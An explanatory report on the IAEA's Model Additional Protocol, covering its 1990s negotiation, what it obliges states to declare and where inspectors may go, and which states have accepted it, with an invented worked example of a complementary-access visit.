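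India, Pakistan and Cuba, which were outside the NPT and had safeguards agreements covering only particular items, insisted that the Protocol did not apply to them. About three-quarters of what they said in the committee was on this point. The majority kept a paragraph inviting such states "that are prepared" to accept some measures to do so. Egypt, Syria and Jordan tried to delete those three words because they left the choice to each state. Israel was one of these states, and Egypt later cited Israel as its reason for refusing the Protocol.

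### Constitutions and "every reasonable effort"

The old agreement mostly covered an industry that governments already licensed and supervised, while the new one covered private laboratories, factories and, in some circumstances, any place in the country. A government might have no legal right to enter these places, let alone bring in foreign inspectors.

In December 1995 Germany said that many separate bodies in its industry and science did nuclear-related research, and that most did not have to register it with the state. In July 1996 Germany and Belgium proposed making the duty to report subject to national law. The Secretariat answered that this would let a government neutralise the Protocol by passing a law. Egypt wanted the preamble to mention constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Six delegations, including Saudi Arabia's, asked to keep Egypt's paragraph, and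 seventeen asked to delete it. Opponents argued that a state exercises its sovereignty when it gives up rights by joining a treaty.

In October 1996 Australia argued that treaty obligations prevail over domestic law, so a state could not sign the Protocol and then cite its own laws as a reason not to comply. Spain accepted the principle but replied that some provisions in the draft broke constitutional rules on private property, and that states could not accept them. It proposed a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for everything else.

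The wording came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a state that gives inspectors less than full access to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. The Secretariat suggested this approach in October, and Britain argued that the phrase "every reasonable effort" could replace every mention of constitutions. Mexico thought the phrase too vague and likely to create loopholes. Britain, the United States and others answered that it carried considerable legal weight, and the chairman stated for the record that it was a serious obligation.

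The final text follows Spain's division fairly closely. A state cannot use its own laws as a reason to withhold the information it must report, or to keep inspectors away from places with nuclear material. It must also provide access to places without nuclear material, but if it cannot, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA without delay by other means. It must make every reasonable effort to report private research into enrichment, reprocessing and some kinds of nuclear waste. It need not report other private research that uses no nuclear material, such as work on reactor design.

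These exceptions would have made little difference in Iraq, where the state ran the program, but they matter more in countries where private companies do the sensitive research.

### Imports and dual-use items

The rules on equipment were weakened the most before the final text. This table shows how they changed across the documents that Rosenthal and colleagues describe.

| Stage | Exports | Imports | Manufacture | Dual-use items |
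|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's plan, January 1992 | Report | Report, with checks on installation | Report production and stocks by location | None |
| Voluntary scheme, February 1993 | Report | None | None | None |
| First draft, November 1995 | Report licences, and actual exports where known | Report where known | Report capacity and output | Any the Board might specify |
| Final text, May 1997 | Report every listed item | Confirm if the IAEA asks | Report the scale of 15 listed activities | None |

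In the summer of 1996, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and Egypt asked to drop the requirement to report imports. Many countries did not license equipment imports, so they had no records to report from. Austria objected that the IAEA needed to know what became of the goods after they arrived. In the compromise, the exporting state reports each sale, and the importing state confirms it only if the IAEA asks. The IAEA probably lost little, because a state with a secret program would not report its purchases honestly. The exporter's report is more useful because the exporting government has less reason to lie.

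The omission of dual-use items was more serious. The Secretariat's third draft listed the manufacture of beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which have ordinary uses but can also help make weapons or plutonium. Japan argued that a country needs tritium only for a hydrogen bomb, and that the new safeguards would stop it from building the atomic bomb it would need first. Australia replied that tritium also boosts ordinary fission weapons, and that a competent beginner could do this. The Secretariat argued for all three but gave way in January 1997. The chairman settled for a statement strongly encouraging states to report such materials voluntarily.

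The United States had wanted to go much further. In 1994 it assumed that states would report work on advanced lasers and high explosives. The Secretariat's first two drafts left room for dual-use equipment, but the third only let the Board add other items later. The final list covers goods specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. That list would probably have missed the rough iron castings that Iraq bought for Tarmiya. The Board can amend it on the advice of a working group of experts open to all members, and states must then apply the change within four months.

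### Why the negotiation succeeded

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the success of the negotiation to American leadership backed by the White House, steady work by Blix and the Secretariat, and the offers from the nuclear-weapon states. They also credit compromise between states that wanted stronger inspections and those that worried about their industries. It also helped that Iraq had alarmed other states and, after its defeat, had no influence over the talks. North Korea added to the alarm, while South Africa, China and France had joined the NPT. Rosenthal and colleagues worked on a US government contract, so their emphasis on American leadership needs checking.

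They quote one outside account that supports them, a paper Oliver Meier wrote for a 1998 conference at Trier University. According to Meier, Germany at first stalled and opposed some of the measures, and changed its position only after Clinton personally called Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Political leaders then overruled industry's objections.

The committee's records suggest that Germany also got something in return. In October 1996 it asked to move private research into the weaker "every reasonable effort" clause, and the United States and most other speakers opposed this. The chairman's next draft made the change anyway, and nobody objected in January. US pressure and concessions to Germany may both have been necessary, and the records do not show which mattered more.

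American leadership also explains little of the wording. The United States failed to get the third draft approved in June 1996 and did not get what it wanted on dual-use equipment. Britain promoted the phrase "every reasonable effort", Belgium suggested the foreword and Canada drew up the list of manufacturing activities. The IAEA credits a major effort by its own staff and the support of "a large number of Member States", though it answers to all its members and so has good reason not to single one out.

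The role of the five nuclear-weapon states is better documented. At the last session, Japan, supported by Germany, stressed that the Board would know their offers before it voted. The five made their offers on the day of the vote, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Board could not have reached consensus without those offers.

The shock of Iraq led governments to take up the subject, but it does not explain why they agreed. In 1992, when that shock was freshest, the Board rejected most of Blix's plan for tracking equipment. Governments accepted a legal duty to report only after four more years of trials and consultation, and after the Secretariat had dropped or softened many of the measures they disliked.

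That account leaves out a simpler reason. The Board was only approving a model, so a government that disliked the text could let it pass and then decline to sign. Egypt had lost the argument over sovereignty, and Brazil had failed to get a rule that the Protocol would take effect only once 50 or 60 states had concluded one, yet the Board's special session on 15 May brought no surprises. Blix then wrote to the states with safeguards agreements, inviting each of them to conclude a Protocol.

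## What the Protocol obliges a state to do

The model text that Blix offered to governments, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, has 18 articles and two annexes. The agency published it in September 1997 and corrected it in 1998, and it is often cited by its document number, INFCIRC/540. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a chapter of the NPT Briefing Book, reprints the corrected version. A state that accepts the Protocol keeps its existing safeguards agreement, but the Protocol prevails where the two conflict.

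### What a state must declare

Article 2 requires the state to report on its nuclear industry from the mine onwards. It must give the location, status and capacity of every uranium mine and ore-processing plant, and their combined annual output. It must also report each place where it holds more than ten tonnes of early-stage uranium. Iraq did not have to report the uranium it made at Al Qaim, but the Protocol would have required it to. The state must also account for material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, because Iraq used such material in some of its secret research.

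These rules can affect even aircraft makers, which sometimes use thorium as a counterweight. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says that a state would have to report an export of more than 20 tonnes of thorium for this use. The reports are simpler than the accounts a state keeps for purer material, because the Protocol does not require detailed accounting at this stage.

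The state supplies a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it, including the building's contents if its use does not make them obvious. At Tuwaitha, these descriptions would have covered the buildings that no inspector had entered.

The state draws the boundary of each site. The Secretariat's third draft, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, required the IAEA to agree to the boundary, but the final text drops this requirement. A government could therefore try to draw the line tightly around its declared plant. To limit this, the Protocol requires the site to include installations beside the plant that serve it, such as waste stores and hot cells. The IAEA can also ask about activities outside the boundary that it thinks might be connected with the site, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer. This rule is meant for places like the abandoned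 laboratory outside the fence at Pelindaba.

The state must also report work that uses no nuclear material. The first annex lists 15 activities, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, making nuclear-grade graphite and building hot cells. The state must give the location and scale of each, whoever owns the business. It must also describe research on enrichment, reactors, reprocessing and similar subjects if it funds, authorises or controls that research, wherever the work takes place. It does not have to report basic science or research on medical and agricultural uses. The rules on private research are looser, as Germany had wanted.

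Finally, the state reports exports of the equipment listed in the second annex and its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. It does not have to report plans that the responsible authorities have not yet approved.

| What the state reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Sites, mines, workshops, research, early-stage and exempted material, ten-year plans | Within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, then an update by 15 May each year |
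| Exports of listed equipment | Every quarter, within 60 days of its end |
| Confirmation of an import that another state has reported | Within 60 days of the IAEA's request |
| Further processing of certain old nuclear waste | 180 days before the work starts |
| Clarification of an earlier declaration | Within 30 days of the IAEA's request, according to its guidance |

A government hiding a weapons program will leave it out of these declarations too. They are still useful because the IAEA can compare them with exporters' reports, satellite images and scientific papers. The declarations also change what counts as a breach. Iraq could legally build a centrifuge factory at Al Furat without telling anyone, but a state with a Protocol breaks its agreement as soon as it makes rotors at a workshop it hasn't declared.

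### Where inspectors may go

Visits under the Protocol are called complementary access. Articles 4 to 6 set out where inspectors may go, what reason they need and what they may do there.

| Place | Reason the IAEA needs | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of a nuclear site | None beyond a selective check for undeclared work | Look round, take swipes, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No exception |
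| Mines, ore plants, stores of early-stage or exempted material, certain waste | None beyond a selective check | Look round, count and sample material, take swipes, examine records | No exception |
| Former nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Declared workshops and research laboratories, and places near a site that the state has described on request | A question or inconsistency in the state's declarations | Look round, take swipes, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
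| Anywhere else in the country | A question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, and look round only if these do not settle the matter | Every reasonable effort at a neighbouring place or by other means |

The IAEA can visit a building on a nuclear site without suspecting anything. To visit a factory or private laboratory it needs a specific question, but that question can be based on information from any source. South Korea proposed that the IAEA be allowed to take samples at such places only when the question arose from the state's own information and from earlier visits. The Secretariat objected that this would rule out published sources, and no other government supported the proposal.

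The access in the last row of the table is the broadest, but it falls well short of "anywhere, anytime". At an undeclared place, inspectors may at first only collect samples. Visits normally take place during working hours, and the state's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them. The IAEA must give written notice of each visit, with its reasons and planned activities.

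Article 4 also bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may not work through a state's list of workshops one by one to verify every entry. This makes inspection less burdensome for states with large industries, but it also leaves most of what they declare unchecked.

If the IAEA has a question, it must give the state a chance to clear it up before asking for a visit, unless it judges that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it may not draw any conclusion until the state has had that chance.

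Some of the administrative articles remove ways for a state to delay inspections. Under the old agreement, the IAEA had to wait for a state to accept each inspector by name. Under the Protocol, a state that does not object within three months has accepted the inspector, and within one month of a request it must issue a visa valid for at least a year. The IAEA can also start using its new powers before the two sides have agreed on detailed procedures, so a state cannot delay inspections by prolonging those talks.

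### Notice

In its first three drafts, the Secretariat proposed 24 hours' notice for most visits and none for inspectors who were already inspecting a site and wanted to see another part of it. In July 1996, Japan asked for 24 hours as the general rule. The Secretariat answered that an inspector in a control room who asked what was behind a door should not have to wait a day, but it accepted that a locked building next door might need some warning.

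After the July meeting, Belgium, Egypt, Germany and Japan proposed 24 hours' notice for every visit, and Argentina warned that getting into private property could take longer. In October, Algeria asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for 48. The old agreements already allowed inspectors to make some routine visits unannounced, so these governments were trying to take back something they had conceded.

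Germany suggested a compromise in January 1997, with 24 hours' notice as the normal rule but two hours or less at a site where inspectors were already working. The Secretariat supported it with results from its field trials. After arriving at a site, inspectors got into the place they asked to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Governments had volunteered for these trials, so access may be much slower where an operator is reluctant.

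Governments still disagreed about allowing access on less than two hours' notice. Japan would accept this only in "exceptional circumstances", such as a "hot pursuit". The Secretariat thought the phrase too dramatic and wanted to cover the more ordinary case of an inspector who sees something puzzling and asks to look at it. The final text allows less than two hours' notice in exceptional circumstances without defining them, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA alone decides when they apply. Syria and Saudi Arabia held out for 48 or even 72 hours' notice, but the chairman refused to reopen the 24-hour rule.

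Short notice matters most on large sites, where staff could move equipment out of the inspectors' way, as Iraq did at Falluja in 1991.

### Managed access

Governments accepted visits to more places partly because they could hide some of what was there. Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, which allows it to shield particular things from inspectors during a visit. One example in the IAEA's guidance is a planned route through a building that keeps inspectors away from dangerous areas but still lets them understand what the building is for.

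The Secretariat left managed access out of its first draft because the old agreement already had some protection for commercial secrets. Its second draft added a managed access article that allowed a state to shield things for safety reasons or to protect commercially sensitive information. Governments then argued about what else to add.

Germany made the best case for a longer list. It had a centrifuge industry and worried that inspectors might learn how to enrich uranium and later spread that knowledge. It cited an agreement of the late 1950s, under which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany kept centrifuge technology secret, as one of the most effective measures ever taken against proliferation. Belgium wanted to protect the physical security of plants. Australia backed this, noting that sites in tense regions might have unusually strict defences that inspectors did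 not need to know about.

Other proposals would have badly weakened the Protocol. Germany asked for an exception for "classified" information, and Australia asked for one on national security grounds. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything classified. The United States, drawing on its arms control inspections with the Soviet Union, supported managed access but warned against letting it cover everything.

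The final text allows a state to shield information for three purposes:

- to stop the spread of information that could help others make nuclear weapons
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The state decides which items fall into these categories, but the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Greece wanted the text to state that the IAEA decides what is necessary. The chairman thought this unneeded because everyone already understood it that way. This understanding appears only in the records of the negotiation, so a government could still dispute it.

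The Secretariat also wanted states to indicate in advance where they would want managed access. South Africa called this impractical, since no government could keep such a list up to date for every building. The final text makes advance indication optional, so a state can first raise the matter when inspectors ask to visit. Rosenthal and colleagues find nothing in the records on how the two sides should agree on shielding within 24 hours, let alone two hours. Brazil's long argument with the IAEA over its shielded centrifuges suggests that such arrangements can take a long time.

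### Environmental sampling

The Protocol provides for two kinds of environmental sampling. In location-specific sampling, which had worked well in Iraq, inspectors collect air, water, soil, plants or surface swipes at one place and its immediate surroundings. In wide-area sampling, they take samples at a set of places to judge whether there is secret nuclear work anywhere in a region.

Some governments feared that contamination might spoil samples or that laboratories might misread them. Brazil wanted its own representative to follow the analysis, which the Secretariat doubted was feasible. Algeria asked for three samples each time, one for the IAEA, one for the state, and one in reserve for disputes. The Secretariat replied that this was already its practice, so the chairman left Algeria's request out of the text.

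Wide-area sampling met more resistance. Mexico called it excessive, and China objected that nobody had shown it worked. European governments wondered what a sample would prove in a region where borders are close and rivers run through several countries with different nuclear industries. Germany proposed the solution that became Article 9. Under it, a state must give access for wide-area sampling, but the IAEA may not request it until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures and the IAEA has consulted the state. Belgium thought states should not commit to something whose implications nobody yet knew. The United States answered that treaties often provide for future possibilities.

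The provision seems never to have been used. The October 2024 update of *Additional Protocol*, a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the US, still describes the Board's approval as something the IAEA would need. Inspectors therefore need to know roughly where to look before they can take samples, which was also the main difficulty in Iraq.

Governments used a similar formula for future inspection techniques. Algeria, Egypt and several others wanted each state to have a veto over new techniques on its territory. Germany replied that inspectors should have the same tools in every country, and proposed that the Board decide. The IAEA can now use a new method at declared places once it has shown that the method works and consulted the state, provided the Board has raised no objection. At undeclared places it still needs the state's agreement for anything beyond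 looking around, taking samples and using radiation detectors.

### An invented example

This case is invented, but the rules and deadlines are real. Country A has a Protocol in force and runs a declared uranium enrichment plant. A declared workshop on the same site makes centrifuges.

**On 3 March**, an IAEA analyst notices a new building in a satellite image, about 400 metres outside the site boundary. It has a large power supply, and trucks drive between it and the workshop. Country A has not declared it. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

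On 10 March, the IAEA asks what the building is for and who runs it. It can ask because the building might be connected with the site. Country A replies on 7 April that a private company stores electric motors there.

On **14 April**, the IAEA goes back to Country A about an inconsistency. Another government's quarterly export report lists frequency changers, which control the speed of centrifuges, and gives this building as the place of use. Ten days later, Country A replies that the equipment is in storage. The IAEA has now given Country A a chance to explain and is not satisfied with the answer.

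At 9 a.m. on 28 April, the IAEA sends written notice that it will visit the next morning, giving its reasons and listing what the inspectors will do. It cannot give just two hours' notice, even if inspectors are at the enrichment plant that day, because the building is outside the plant's site.

Because Country A has described the building, inspectors may look round it from the start. If Country A had refused to answer the earlier question, the wording of Articles 5 and 6 would have allowed inspectors only to take samples at first. The rule seems to give a small advantage to a state that refuses to answer.

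**29 April, 9 a.m.** Country A asks for managed access because the design of the company's machines for balancing centrifuge rotors is sensitive. It proposes to cover the machines and keep one room closed. The inspectors accept the covers but say they cannot rule out a small enrichment plant without seeing the room. Country A then covers the equipment in that room and lets them walk through it. They take swipe samples from floors, air vents and the outside of the covered machines, and examine the company's shipping records.

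**28 June.** This is the deadline for the IAEA to tell Country A what it did during the visit, 60 days afterwards.

**20 July.** The laboratory results arrive. The Protocol sets no time limit for the analysis, but the IAEA must send the state the results within 30 days of establishing them, so by 19 August. The swipes show a few particles of low-enriched uranium, at the enrichment level the declared plant produces. Staff could have carried them in on their shoes. The records show that the company has been assembling centrifuges in the building since winter.

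The IAEA finds no sign of secret enrichment, but finds that Country A failed to declare a centrifuge assembly shop. Country A has to correct its declaration, and the IAEA takes the episode into account when it draws its yearly conclusions. The process has taken more than five months, although the visit needed only a day's notice.

If the laboratory had found uranium enriched far beyond the declared level, the IAEA would have had to ask Country A to explain it, and the explanation might never have come. This happened in Iran, which had signed a Protocol in 2003 and was applying it provisionally, though it had not brought it into force. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places. In June 2025 the IAEA's Director General told the Board that the agency had been seeking explanations ever since. The Protocol gave inspectors access to the places, but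 no way to make a government explain truthfully what they found.

### The broader conclusion

Every year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state with a safeguards agreement. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), it can conclude at most that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, if it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

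Signing the Protocol does not bring the broader conclusion automatically. For each country, a group of IAEA staff compares the state's declarations with inspection results, samples, satellite images and other information, and follows up anything that does not fit. The IAEA reported in a 2002 booklet that it had drawn this conclusion for nine states for 2001. According to the EU, the number had reached 75 by June 2026, with evaluations under way for another 63.

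The evaluation can take a long time, and the IAEA must repeat it every year. The United Arab Emirates brought its Protocol into force in December 2010, but the country has received the conclusion for only four years, according to Rasheed (2026) in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*

The main practical benefit is that the IAEA may need fewer routine inspections. For example, it can cut back on spent fuel checks, as Blix's advisers suggested in 1993. The IAEA calls the resulting mix of old and new measures "integrated safeguards".

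The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how it now plans inspections for states with the broader conclusion. Analysts identify every route by which the state could get material for a bomb and sort the routes by estimated time, into up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. Quicker routes, and those that use plutonium, highly enriched uranium or sensitive plants, get more inspection. The analysts then set a target for detecting each step. Inspectors can rely on ordinary inspections to detect steps at declared plants, but they rely mainly on complementary access and analysis at headquarters to detect possible secret steps.

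By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied this method to 45 states. The expected number of visits a year stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few. These figures do not measure how much a state gains by accepting the Protocol, because all 45 already had the broader conclusion and the IAEA was comparing its new method with its old one. The IAEA also had to keep the new method within its existing budget, which made a large increase unlikely.

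The preamble commits the IAEA to keep its activities under the Protocol to the minimum consistent with the Protocol's purpose, but the text does not promise lighter inspection. A government deciding whether to accept the Protocol therefore had to weigh definite new duties, most due within 180 days, against a reduction in routine visits that might come years later and could be reversed by the IAEA.

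## Which states accepted, how fast and on what terms

The Board approved the first Protocols with individual states on 23 September 1997. Of these, Australia's came into force that December, Georgia's in 2003, Armenia's and Uruguay's in 2004, and the Philippines' in 2010. By the end of 1999 only eight states had a Protocol in force, including the Holy See and Monaco.

Today's total of about 140 non-nuclear-weapon states is a poor measure of how well the Protocol covers the world's nuclear industry, because Monaco counts as much as Japan.

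### What the totals include

Sources give different totals for the same year because they count different things. The widest count covers every Protocol in force, including the limited versions that the five nuclear-weapon states and India negotiated. A narrower count covers only states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) and a Protocol. It is more useful because the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion only for these states. In the mid-2000s the IAEA also counted a few states that were applying a Protocol before it came into force.

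| Date | All Protocols in force | States with both agreements | Broader conclusions for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | 1 | 1 | |
| End of 1998 | 5 | 5 | |
| End of 1999 | 8 | 8 | |
| End of 2003 | | 40 (some not yet in force) | |
| End of 2004 | | 61 (some not yet in force) | |
| End of 2005 | | 70 (some not yet in force) | 24 |
| End of 2006 | | 75 | 32 |
| End of 2016 | 129 | | |
| End of 2023 | | 136 | 74 |
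| End of 2024 | 143 | 137 | 75 |
| End of 2025 | | 138 | 75 |
| June 2026 | | 140 | |

The figures up to 1999 come from the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list covering every state. That list gives counts that are too low for most of the 2000s, because Poland, Hungary and several others had their own Protocols before joining the EU, but the list shows only the later date when each joined the EU's Protocol. The figures for 2003 to 2006 come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2004*, *Safeguards Statement for 2005* and *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007). The 2023 figures come from the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

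At the latest count, 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, including Guinea and Somalia, which had just joined, as the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the Board on 9 June. The five nuclear-weapon states and India also have Protocols, which brings the total to 146.

Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), in its yearly review of nuclear disarmament, reports that 144 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The IAEA gives 138 for the same date, and the other six are the nuclear-weapon states and India. Neither count includes Taiwan, although the IAEA applies the Protocol's measures there.

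The largest single increase came on 30 April 2004, when the EU's Protocol took effect for 13 non-nuclear-weapon states. They account for more than half of that year's rise from 40 to 61 states with a Protocol in force. Growth has since slowed, and the states joining have been smaller. Fourteen states brought a Protocol into force between the end of 2016 and the end of 2024. Of these, Thailand and Serbia had research reactors, and Russia was building one for Bolivia.

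The number of states with a broader conclusion has nearly stopped growing. Lesotho received its first for 2023 and, according to the IAEA, Morocco did for 2024, which brought the total to 75. It was still 75 for 2025. Mexico's Protocol came into force in 2011, but the country still had no broader conclusion at the end of 2024, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's table. A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine, where the war keeps inspectors from checking some of the declared material.

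### Small states and the ten with something to inspect

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), a yearly review of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, counts 188 states that have none. Of these, 101 have so little nuclear material that the IAEA has suspended some of the ordinary safeguards rules for them under a "small quantities protocol". Inspectors lose very little if one of these 101 states, such as Tuvalu or San Marino, never accepts the Additional Protocol.

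Sixty-four of the 188 states have nuclear facilities, and 54 of those have a Protocol in force. The ten that do not are Algeria, Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. The figure of 54 out of 64 is therefore a better measure of the Protocol's reach than the total number of states that have one. In 2004, 61 states applied a Protocol, and 41 of them had what the IAEA calls significant nuclear activities. The total then more than doubled, while the number with something to inspect rose by about 13. That increase is approximate because the IAEA and the Ban Monitor use different criteria to decide which states to count.

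Small states also account for most of the very fast acceptances. By the dates on the IAEA's list, 34 states brought the Protocol into force on the day they signed it. Most had little or no nuclear industry, though the 34 include Indonesia and South Africa. Ten states on the list took more than ten years after signing: Andorra, Benin, Cameroon, Honduras, Namibia, the Philippines, Senegal, Thailand, Timor-Leste and the United States. Guinea, which signed in 2011 and joined in 2026, is an eleventh. Most of these governments probably just had more urgent business, so a long delay is weak evidence about a government's intentions.

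### South Korea's first declaration

South Korea signed in June 1999 and brought its Protocol into force on 19 February 2004, which gave it 180 days to prepare its first declaration. That August it told the IAEA about experiments it should have reported years earlier.

The Director General reported the quantities to the Board that November. In early 2000, scientists at the state atomic research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of about 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. In 1982, researchers in Seoul had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium from uranium irradiated in a research reactor. South Korea had also made about 150 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it, and some of that metal was used in the laser experiments.

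The plutonium came to roughly 1/11,000 of a significant quantity, about a seventh of what Iraq had separated at Tuwaitha. Nobody could build a weapon from such amounts, but the experiments were still worth knowing about, because a laboratory that can enrich a few milligrams of uranium to 77 percent has learned something it could later use on a larger scale.

South Korea's existing safeguards agreement had already required it to report this work, since all of it used nuclear material. The Protocol made detection more likely, because from 2004 the IAEA could ask to visit the laser laboratory and take swipe samples there. Its inspectors had also found traces of plutonium in samples from hot cells in Seoul in the late 1990s, so the government could expect more questions. The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge and that it had found out while preparing the declaration.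 That may well be true, though it would have had reason to say so either way.

The Board called the failures a matter of serious concern but, noting the small quantities and the country's cooperation, did not report South Korea to the Security Council. The IAEA later drew the broader conclusion for it. The Board was also considering Iran's unreported enrichment work at that session, and Iran could reasonably complain that the governors were easier on an American ally. But leniency was probably the better policy. If the Board had punished a government for what it disclosed in its first declaration, governments still deciding whether to sign would have had a new reason to stay out, or to sign and leave things out of their declarations.

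The Protocol made South Korea's government search its own records. This case doesn't show that the Protocol finds secret programs, because South Korea had no live program to protect when it made the disclosure. Some governments went further than the IAEA required. Sweden, for example, had a historian reconstruct its nuclear weapons research from 1945 to 1968.

### The American, Chinese and Russian versions

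The nuclear-weapon states promised in 1997 to accept some of the Protocol's measures, and each wrote its own text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2021) says these Protocols, and India's, differ significantly from the model.

| State | Signed | In force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | December 1998 | March 2002 | Nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states |
| France | September 1998 | April 2004 | Activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states |
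| United Kingdom | September 1998, and again in June 2018 | April 2004, then December 2020 | Activities involving non-nuclear-weapon states |
| Russia | March 2000 | October 2007 | Nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states |
| United States | June 1998 | January 2009 | The whole model text, with a national-security exclusion |
| India | May 2009 | July 2014 | Mainly nuclear exports |

Britain signed twice because it left Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, through which it had accepted its first Protocol.

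The United States accepted the most provisions and took the longest to do so. Its text repeats the whole model protocol and adds an exclusion for "activities with direct national security significance" and for the places and information connected with them. This is much stronger than managed access, which must still let inspectors resolve their questions. Under the exclusion, the United States can keep inspectors out altogether, and it alone decides when the exclusion applies.

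The United States had pushed other governments to hurry in 1996, but it was slow to put the Protocol into effect itself. The Senate consented in March 2004. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2004) argued in its report on the agreement that the existing inspection system had been enough to stop weapons programs in advanced industrial countries, but had not kept pace with the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Congress passed the law needed to apply the Protocol to private companies only in December 2006, and federal agencies then had to write the regulations.

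The US Additional Protocol does little to help catch cheats. Its value was political, because governments such as Germany's had complained that inspections put their companies at a disadvantage, and American companies would now fill in the same forms and could receive the same visits.

The narrow Chinese and Russian versions do almost nothing to meet that complaint about fairness, but they keep much of the benefit for inspection because they cover what matters most for detecting secret programs elsewhere. A report that a Chinese company has sold centrifuge parts to a third country could be very useful to an IAEA analyst, who would learn nothing about the buyer from visiting a Chinese power station.

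There is little evidence that the American example persuaded other states. Seventy-five non-nuclear-weapon states had a Protocol in force by the end of 2006, when the American one still lacked its implementing regulations. None of the ten states listed above has brought one into force since January 2009. The 1997 offers helped get the text agreed, but carrying them out seems to have made much less difference.

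### The European Union and Japan

Japan was the first state with nuclear power stations to bring a Protocol into force, in December 1999, a year after signing. The EU took more than five years because its Protocol could take effect only when every member had ratified it. It came into force the day before ten new members joined.

The EU and Japan were already among the most heavily inspected places in the world. Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment plants, and Japan chose to reprocess spent fuel, so inspectors had to watch large amounts of sensitive material. EU states also admit Euratom inspectors. The Protocol also required declarations about thousands of buildings, workshops and research projects.

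These states had the most to gain if the IAEA cut routine visits as agreed. Japan has received the IAEA's broader conclusion every year since 2004. By the end of 2024, according to Hiroshima Prefecture, 71 non-nuclear-weapon states were under the lighter integrated safeguards.

It is difficult to say how much the inspection load fell. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2004* (2005) counts 2,302 inspections. For 2024 the agency reports more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities", but this is a wider category, and the amount of material and the number of plants under safeguards have kept growing. Japan has also accepted much more than occasional visits. It runs a laboratory jointly with the IAEA at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, and monitoring equipment for its new plutonium fuel factory will send data to the agency with no inspector present. For sensitive plants, the bargain has therefore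 partly meant replacing visits with permanent instruments.

### Iran and the states that signed but never ratified

Iran has applied the Protocol twice without ever ratifying it. Article 17 allows a state to do this provisionally while ratification is pending. Iran signed in December 2003, under pressure over enrichment work it had hidden, and agreed to act as though the Protocol were in force. It stopped in February 2006, when the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. It started again on 16 January 2016 under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, which the United States left in 2018. According to a timeline by ABC 17 News, Iran told the IAEA in a letter on 15 February 2021 that it would stop on 23 February. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA 2026), and in July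 Iran suspended cooperation by law. Both times Iran had offered the extra access as part of a political bargain, and the inspectors lost it when the bargain failed.

Ten other states have signed a Protocol and not ratified it. Three of them have nuclear facilities:

- **Algeria** has two research reactors, and signed in February 2018, more than 13 years after the Board approved its text.
- **Belarus** signed in November 2005 and has since opened a Russian-built nuclear power station.
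- **Malaysia** signed the same month, after a Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

Kiribati signed an Additional Protocol in 2004, Tunisia in 2005, Zambia in 2009, Myanmar in 2013, Laos in 2014, Sierra Leone in 2022 and Nauru in 2024. The Ban Monitor lists none of them as having nuclear facilities.

### What separates acceptors from holdouts

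At the end of 2025, 184 of the 188 states (98 percent) had in force the comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) that the NPT requires, and 138 (73 percent) had a Protocol, which the NPT leaves optional. Some of the gap exists because the CSA is older, and states have had more than 50 years to conclude one.

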